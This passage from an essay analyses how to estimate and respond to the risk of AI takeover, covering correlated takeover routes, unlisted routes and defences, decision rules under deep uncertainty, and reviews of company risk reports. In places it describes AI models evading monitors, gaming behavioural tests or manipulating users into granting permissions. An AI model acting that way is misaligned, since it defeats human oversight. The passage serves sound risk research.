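Routes to takeover are probably not independent, because most of them depend on how easily an AI can turn intelligence into power. If this is easy, an AI might succeed through hacking, biology, persuasion or business. All of these become harder if an AI's plans keep failing because people are unpredictable and experiments are slow.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that intelligence converts readily into power, in which case each of ten routes has a 40% chance of working. Otherwise each has a 1% chance. Once we know which of these situations we are in, the routes are independent. The chance that at least one works is:

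0.3 × (1 − 0.6^10) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.37

On average, each route has a 12.7% chance of working, since 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.127. Someone who knew only this average and assumed the routes were independent would calculate a 1 − 0.873^10, or about 74%, chance that at least one works. That is about twice the right answer, even though the probability used for each route is correct.

Silver made the same mistake in reverse when he treated linked events as unrelated, which makes a chain of successes look too unlikely. The same assumption makes a long list of routes look too dangerous.

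The table below gives the total for lists of different lengths and for different views of the general premise.

| Chance that intelligence converts readily into power | Five routes | Ten routes | Twenty routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 26% |
| 30% | 31% | 37% | 43% |
| 60% | 57% | 63% | 67% |

Expanding the list from ten routes to twenty adds between four and eight percentage points to the total probability. Raising the probability of the general premise from 30% to 60% adds 26 points to the total for ten routes. To improve their estimate, people should therefore spend more time on the premise than on finding more routes.

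The example also applies to the dispute about nanotechnology. Suppose we learn that one of the ten routes cannot work. Removing it lowers the total only from 37% to 36%. But its failure is also some evidence that intelligence does not readily convert into power. In the example, that evidence lowers the chance that intelligence does readily convert into power from 30% to 21%, which brings the total down to about 27%. How much titotal's doubts about nanobots should reassure people therefore depends on the reason for them. If the problem is specific to diamond, it hardly affects the other routes, but if clever designs usually need years of laboratory work, most of the other routes are less likely to succeed too.

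Published versions of the takeover argument also rely on the general premise. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard case before criticising it. The step about taking control rests on at least one of two possibilities: superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly, or it gradually accumulates power and resources. Both depend on the general premise, because the fast one assumes that far greater intelligence would provide overwhelming abilities and the slow one assumes that it would make resources easier to get. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states the premise more openly, saying that early AIs with human-level scientific reasoning will, by default, become capable enough to kill everyone if they want to, without naming a route.

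Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, instead lists what would have to go right for people to survive, including technical solutions, sensible governments and careful companies, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Describing disaster as one thing going wrong is consistent with describing survival as many things going right. As a commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* pointed out, anyone can rewrite one form as the other.

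Soares accepts that he cannot just multiply the chances of solving each problem, because they all depend on how competent humanity is. He writes that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the probability that he is "simply wrong about humanity's (future) competence". He then argues from the response to COVID-19 that this competence is low. This is the right way to make the argument, because it supports his claim about competence instead of only adding problems to the list.

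But titotal replied that Soares had left out another shared cause. Soares took it as nearly certain that an early hostile AI would defeat humanity, and had not stated this as a premise. If such an AI would probably lose, people could still be in control even if the world failed most of the tests on Soares's list.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Any list of routes is probably incomplete. Sotala's table of abilities that might let an AI take over includes cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation, followed by "something else". Philosophers of science call an entry like this a catch-all hypothesis. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Abner Shimony introduced the term for the possibility that every hypothesis anyone has seriously proposed is false.

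A forecaster who leaves out the catch-all gives it a probability of zero. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician Dennis Lindley said his probabilities applied only to the hypotheses people had suggested, and he would bring in a brilliant new one if somebody thought of it. His colleague Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a probability of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley answered that its probability had never been zero, only some small number ε.

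*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes how proposing a new theory splits the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. Forecasters can treat takeover stories the same way. If a forecaster has given "something else" a 10% chance and then reads a convincing new story, she should move part of that 10% to the story. She should raise her total probability of takeover only if the story is more plausible than she had expected the missing stories to be.

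Deciding how large the catch-all should be is much harder. To test a theory against it, a scientist has to know how probable the evidence would be if some unknown theory were true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Rowbottom quotes in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, called this question "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science.

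The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks history gives a partial answer. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but this works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford studied past cases in which they had not, and inferred that today's scientists are probably missing serious rivals too, which is known as the problem of unconceived alternatives. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a similar worry earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he questioned whether a decisive experiment against the particle theory of light would prove that light is a wave, asking, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists later found that light fits neither picture completely.

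A large catch-all limits how confident anyone can become in a particular theory. Suppose scientists give theory A a probability of 40%, theory B 20% and the catch-all 40%. If an experiment rules out B and has no bearing on the other two, A and the catch-all rise to 50% each. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses this kind of calculation to explain Stanford's argument, but then objects that Stanford's cases show only that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that such alternatives exist in any particular field today. Similarly, a proofreader who often misses errors gives us little reason to think that a particular page contains one.

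Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* adds that the chance that scientists have missed a rival theory depends on how their community works and how long it has had the current theory. If many people have searched hard for an alternative and found none, that is evidence that there is none. Similarly, Kaufman's cryonics estimate included a chance that something "other" would go wrong, and he cut most of it after long discussions made him more confident that his list of problems was complete. People have looked for ways to break into computers for decades, but hardly anyone has had the chance to test what a far-superhuman AI could do, so a forecaster has less reason to cut the probability given to unlisted routes.

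### From missing theories to missing technologies

Rowbottom extends Stanford's argument beyond theories to instruments, methods and experiments. Some of his examples support the idea that people overlook useful things that are within reach. One is the blind experiment, in which participants do not know which treatment they are receiving. People could have run one centuries earlier, since it requires little more than hiding some information, but the first on record took place in the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated claims about animal magnetism.

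But having an idea is sometimes easier than carrying it out. Rowbottom also mentions Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested Einstein's theory of gravity with gyroscopes. It launched more than forty years after a physicist proposed the experiment. An AI might think of such an experiment in a minute but still need people to build the satellite.

Theories also differ from routes because some account of light must be true, even if every theory scientists have proposed is false, whereas there may be no route to takeover. Ruling out known theories therefore makes the catch-all more probable, but the failure of known routes may make unknown routes less probable. In the example with the shared cause, the tenth route starts with a 12.7% chance of working. If we learn that the other nine have failed, its chance falls to about 1.2%, because their failure makes it almost certain that intelligence does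 not convert readily into power.

People will probably invent devices that nobody has imagined yet, as they have in the past. But the claim that one of these devices would let an AI overpower everyone still depends on the general argument that some decisive technology exists.

### Unknown defences

A forecaster who raises her estimate because of unknown routes should also lower it because of unknown defences and obstacles. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". Less than three years later, British engineers showed that they could detect an aircraft with radio waves, and in 1940 radar helped fighter pilots find German bombers. Many bombers still got through, but the defence was much better than Baldwin expected. Attackers also run into unexpected obstacles, like the one Philip Moriarty's team met when they could not repair a microscope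 tip on diamond.

Suppose known routes give an AI a 30% chance of taking control, and a forecaster adds a 20% chance that some unknown route would work if the known ones failed. The total rises to 44%. If there is also a 32% chance that an unexpected obstacle or defence would stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed, the total falls back to about 30%. Nobody has a good way of estimating either the 20% or the 32%, so it would be arbitrary to include only one of them.

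People have some advantages even if, as Sotala says, they must block every pathway and the AI needs only one to work. A plan usually has several steps, and spoiling one may be enough to stop it. A single defence can also block many routes at once, as security that kept Sable from stealing its own weights would have done.

Failed attacks might help people find such defences. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several AIs attack early, despite poor odds, because each fears a more capable rival will act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The people who survive would know far more about how AIs attack, but Sotala warns that the turmoil could also weaken the institutions that have to deal with the next attack.

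People who expect takeover can reply that a far more capable AI should find more of the unknown routes, and foresee more of the unknown defences, than its opponents. In his answer to titotal, Bensinger argues that AI could be that capable because he thinks human scientific ability is a poor accident of evolution that engineers could greatly improve on. His evidence includes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself for about 72 hours and surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years. He calls this a strong hint, though not proof, that human reasoning is similarly weak in the sciences. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI has many advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of these could be enough for AI to quickly outperform people.

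This reply again depends on the general premise. AlphaGo Zero knew the exact rules of Go and could play as many games as it liked, so its progress depended almost entirely on computing. An AI would have a similar lead in finding routes to takeover only if discovery mostly takes thinking. Yudkowsky and titotal disagree about whether this is true of nanotechnology.

Adding unknown routes to an estimate can therefore count the same premise twice. In the example with ten known routes, if intelligence converts easily into power, an AI almost always wins with those routes alone, so further routes can add almost nothing to the probability. If intelligence does not convert easily, the AI has no great advantage in finding routes, and unknown defences may offset the unknown routes.

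Unknown routes matter more to someone who accepts the general premise but doubts most of the stories. If she knew of only one route and kept the other numbers from the example, she would put the chance of takeover at 12.7%. Allowing for routes that only the AI could find might raise this to a little over 30%. To raise her estimate much further, she would need a reason to think it more likely that intelligence converts easily into power.

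## What can be decided when the possibilities cannot be listed

Forecasters don't agree on how easily intelligence converts into power, but governments and AI companies already have to decide which AI systems to build and what to let them do, and carrying on as before is also a decision. A very rough estimate of the danger is enough for some of these choices, while others depend on numbers that nobody can defend.

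### Four kinds of uncertainty

A casino with a roulette wheel faces risk in the strict sense. Its owners don't know where the ball will land, but they know every possible result and its probability. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people in business often have no such probabilities. Economists now use the term Knightian uncertainty when people know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for saying how likely each one is, as when someone draws from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions.

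Deep uncertainty is a broader term, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND use when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. For example, engineers planning a sea wall to last until 2100 may disagree about how fast the ice sheets will melt, and residents may disagree about how much of the old harbour is worth saving.

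Unawareness means that some possibilities have not occurred to anyone. Around 1930, refrigerator makers began replacing poisonous coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed safe because they were neither flammable nor very toxic. A careful buyer could have listed leaks, fires and breakdowns, but would not have thought of damage to the ozone layer, which chemists first warned about in 1974. She could have added a catch-all hypothesis to acknowledge that her list was incomplete, but she still would not have known whether the missing item was good or bad.

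Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why unawareness is hard to avoid in arguments about superhuman AI. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so the routes that only a superhuman AI would find are missing from every list. People who think of a convincing route may also hesitate to publish it. To show how an expert can miss a possibility, Nielsen gives the example of William Leahy, the American admiral who headed the military staff when the Second World War ended. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without nuclear physics, it seems absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

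### When a range of probabilities is enough

People who cannot settle on one probability can use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Suppose a government thinks the chance of losing control to AI is somewhere between 1% and 40%, and cannot honestly narrow it further. It counts loss of control as a loss of 10,000 points. A precaution is then worth taking if:

probability × share of the danger removed × 10,000 > cost of the precaution

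A government could require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep working backups and enough trained staff to manage without AI. Suppose this rule removes a tenth of the danger and costs 2 points. The benefit is 10 points at a probability of 1% and 400 points at 40%. The benefit exceeds the cost at every probability in the range, so the government can adopt the rule without settling the argument about nanotechnology or any other route.

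Suppose a twenty-year ban on building far-superhuman AI would halve the danger but lose 500 points, mostly by delaying new medicines and other benefits. Halving the danger is worth 50 points if the probability is 1% and 2,000 points if it is 40%. The ban is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%, and the government's range includes values above and below that.

If the government used the middle of its range, its decision would depend on which average it chose. The ordinary average of 1% and 40% is 20.5%, which favours the ban. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 6.3%, which counts against the ban.

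One rule for decisions like this, called maximality, is to prefer one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, the government has no reason to prefer either the ban or going without it, but that doesn't make the two equally good. If they were exactly equal, reducing the ban's harm from 500 points to 490 would make the ban the better choice. With the range, the reduction only moves the break-even probability from 10% to 9.8%, and the rule still favors neither option. The government would have to find evidence that narrows the range, design a better ban, or decide on other grounds, such as whether a few companies have the right to impose this risk on everyone.

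### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Nobody has a record of past cases or a tested theory for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates come from personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers make this judgement look more scientific than it is. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't show whether she can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance of something that has never happened.

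In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions. The two groups had months to exchange arguments and were offered rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates barely moved closer together.

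But a government that ignores the estimates still has to choose a policy, and leaving AI companies alone is a bet that the danger is small or that intervening would be worse. A large disagreement doesn't always matter either. If 0.38% and 3% were estimates of loss of control, both would justify the backup rule in the example, which breaks even at 0.2%, but not the ban. The objection is therefore much stronger against an expensive policy that rests on one disputed number than against a cheap policy that would be sensible anywhere in a wide range. Someone could still undo the case for the backup rule by extending the range down to one in a million, so people who use ranges have to defend the endpoints they chose.

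### Planning for the worst case

Another way to decide without probabilities is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If unrestricted development could end in permanent loss of control, and a ban could at worst delay medical progress by decades, maximin favours the ban.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is usually a terrible basis for regulation, because people who follow it give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. For example, someone with a nonfatal illness would refuse any drug that had ever killed a patient. Sunstein thinks the rule may make sense when the worst case is a catastrophe and officials cannot assign probabilities. Even then, he finds the choice difficult if removing the danger would be very expensive or require giving up an extraordinary gain. Far-superhuman AI is a hard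 case because many of the people who want to build it expect it to cure most diseases.

Sunstein has long argued that precaution can forbid every option at once. A ban on far-superhuman AI could also end in loss of control if a reckless government ignored it and built the AI first. Supporters of a ban can reply that this is less likely than disaster without one. They may be right, but they are then comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

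Maximin also depends on a complete list of worst cases. A refrigerator maker who followed it in 1930 would have chosen chlorofluorocarbons, because their worst known effects were mild and the other coolants could poison a sleeping family. No one knew then that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer.

### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a more flexible method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer to test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with it and run the tests again. Analysts usually try to agree on a forecast and then find the best policy for it, but here they want a policy that does acceptably in as many futures as possible, even if it isn't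 the best in any of them. Such policies often include a trigger for changing course. For example, a city might build a modest sea wall on wide foundations and decide in advance how far the sea must rise before it makes the wall taller.

The same reasoning applies in a small example with two possible futures for AI. The table shows invented losses for three policies, and higher numbers are worse.

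| Policy | AI gains power easily | AI gains power slowly |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 90 | 0 |
| Ban now | 10 | 50 |
| Continue, but stop at a warning sign | 25 | 10 |

Analysts often compare policies by regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The largest regret for having no limits is 80, because a ban would do that much better if AI gained power easily. The largest regret is 50 for the ban and only 15 for the policy with a warning sign, so the policy with a warning sign looks robust.

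That conclusion depends on people noticing the warning sign. If they missed it, the loss in the first column would be 90, the same as with no limits. Robust decision making is useful for finding weaknesses like this, but the computer can test only what somebody has put into the model. A policy could pass ten thousand tests that all left out the same danger. Success in 95% of the tests also does not mean a 95% chance of success, because the analysts decided which futures to include.

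### When unknown effects could go either way

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni draws a more radical conclusion from unawareness. He considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, present and future. Most of the effects of their actions lie in the far future, and many have not occurred to them. He argues that they may therefore have no reason to expect one action to turn out better than another, or to expect the two to be equally good, in which case they should suspend judgement.

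He discusses a pause in AI development, which could give safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But the researchers might spend the time studying models too unlike the dangerous ones to learn much. Unused computing power might build up and make progress more sudden when the pause ended, or careful developers might stop while careless ones carried on. Suppose the chance of losing control is exactly 20%. On the points scale used earlier, a pause that halved the danger would gain 1,000 points, while one that increased it by a fifth would lose 400. Knowing the 20% precisely doesn't help anyone who cannot say which of these effects is more likely. Research on one of the questions about a pause may not help either, if the decision still depends on the others.

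Critics reply that this argument would make ordinary life impossible too. A person about to eat a sandwich cannot rule out dangers she has never imagined. DiGiovanni answers that this person understands roughly what food does to her body and has eaten many sandwiches safely. The critics think the difference is one of degree, since people who forecast wars and elections also face possibilities they haven't listed, and some of them still do much better than chance. Some critics add that unknown effects should cancel out on average. This is less convincing, because saying that the unknown benefits and harms balance exactly is a precise estimate with no basis.

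DiGiovanni's argument has less force against narrower aims. A government that wants to keep control of AI for the next twenty years doesn't have to add up every effect on the far future, and it understands some of the mechanisms well. For example, an AI without a network connection cannot email a laboratory, whatever else may be unknown. Nobody understands nearly as well how an international ban would affect relations between rival powers. DiGiovanni also allows people who have suspended judgement about the total effects to choose on other moral grounds.

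### How much technical detail each measure needs

Measures against loss of control differ in what people have to know before they can use them.

| Measure | What people need to know first | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on building far-superhuman AI | How to recognise such an AI before it is finished | Developers reach the same capability in a way the limits don't cover |
| Restricted permissions | What each tool or password lets an AI do | The AI finds a use that nobody expected |
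| General resilience | What essential services depend on | The damage spreads too fast for people to repair |
| Screening of DNA orders | Which orders are dangerous | The AI uses a new design or a different route |

Limiting the development of far-superhuman AI requires almost no predictions about other future technologies. If nobody builds the AI, it cannot take control through nanomachines, bank fraud or a method no human would think of. But setting the limits does require a forecast about AI itself. For example, a cap on the computing power used for training would become less effective as developers learned to train equally capable models with less.

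DNA screening is at the other extreme, because somebody must already have identified biology as a route and worked out what to look for. Companies compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms. The new proteins in Yudkowsky's story might match none of these, and the companies could then stop the order only by also asking who wanted it and why. In the earlier example of ten routes with a shared cause, closing one route lowered the total probability by about a percentage point. Screening may still be well worth doing, because it is cheap and also works against human attackers, and because RAND considered engineered diseases a plausible route to extinction.

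Restricting what an AI may do requires detailed knowledge of present technology. Stix and colleagues recommend a principle from computer security called least privilege, under which an AI gets only the permissions it needs for its task. To apply it, someone first has to go through everything else the AI could do with each tool. The researchers warn that a highly advanced AI might get around these limits by manipulating poorly informed users into granting it more permissions.

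Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They also criticise people who fear superintelligence for assuming, as its promoters do, that it would overcome every obstacle in society. That assumption makes slowing AI down seem like the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect the pace of change to depend mostly on people and organisations.

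A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better prepared for a hostile AI, a software fault or a flood. Its managers need to know what the hospital depends on, but not what will go wrong. Another reason to prepare this way, according to Nielsen, is that the harm an invention can do depends partly on what people already have in place. A disease that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is immune. But he also thinks some inventions may be almost impossible to defend against in any circumstances.

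Resilience also takes time to work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest building AI tools that help people make decisions together, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Neither step requires predicting an invention. But both would make governments rely more on AI, which could speed up gradual disempowerment if the AI were misaligned.

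The case for resilience is weakest against an AI that deliberately attacks people's ability to recover. Backups are much less useful if the AI has secretly corrupted them, or if the people who would restore them are taking its advice. How much to spend on resilience therefore still depends on how easily AI can gain power. Kapoor and his colleagues expect institutions to slow AI's gains in power, so they would spend more on resilience than someone who expects an AI to outmanoeuvre those institutions.

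### What a judgement of low risk can rest on

AI companies already have to judge whether their models are too dangerous to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent the problems it knew about from causing a catastrophe. If the company had missed such misalignment, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

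METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

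A judgement based on an AI's limited capabilities does not require anyone to list the possible routes to a takeover. An AI that cannot carry out any long and difficult project without making serious mistakes will probably fail at a takeover whichever technology it tries to use. This reason for confidence no longer applies once models overcome those limits.

It may also be hard to tell when that happens. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 very hard software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its abilities. METR could not find one, and the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

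Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, much like the warning sign in the table of policies. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who had seen a great deal of private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations. A policy of stopping at a warning sign is much less robust if well-informed people with the same evidence can disagree about whether the sign has appeared.

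For more capable models, a company could try to show that the AI is not inclined to take control. The evidence would come mostly from behavioural tests, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on the tests. Good results from one model also may not apply to the next, because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, as Anthropic accepts.

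The company could instead rely on safeguards that would work even if the AI were hostile, such as monitoring and restricted permissions. Researchers can test these by telling a model to get past them, but they learn only what that model can do. A far more capable model might find ways around the safeguards that nobody thought to test, so unlisted routes would matter again. Jurkovic and colleagues had doubts even about present monitoring, because examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made it look weaker than the published evidence did.

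Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies can copy what works and independent scientists can check the conclusions. But a detailed account of how a company works could help its competitors build more powerful models sooner. Anthropic gave that reason for withholding evidence from METR's November assessment.

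More evidence would be especially valuable about whether different safeguards could fail for the same reason. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AI is so far beyond its developers that it can defeat all three. The total is then:

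0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would leave this at about 5%. To lower it much further, the company would need good evidence that the AI is not that far ahead, or would have to avoid building an AI that might be.
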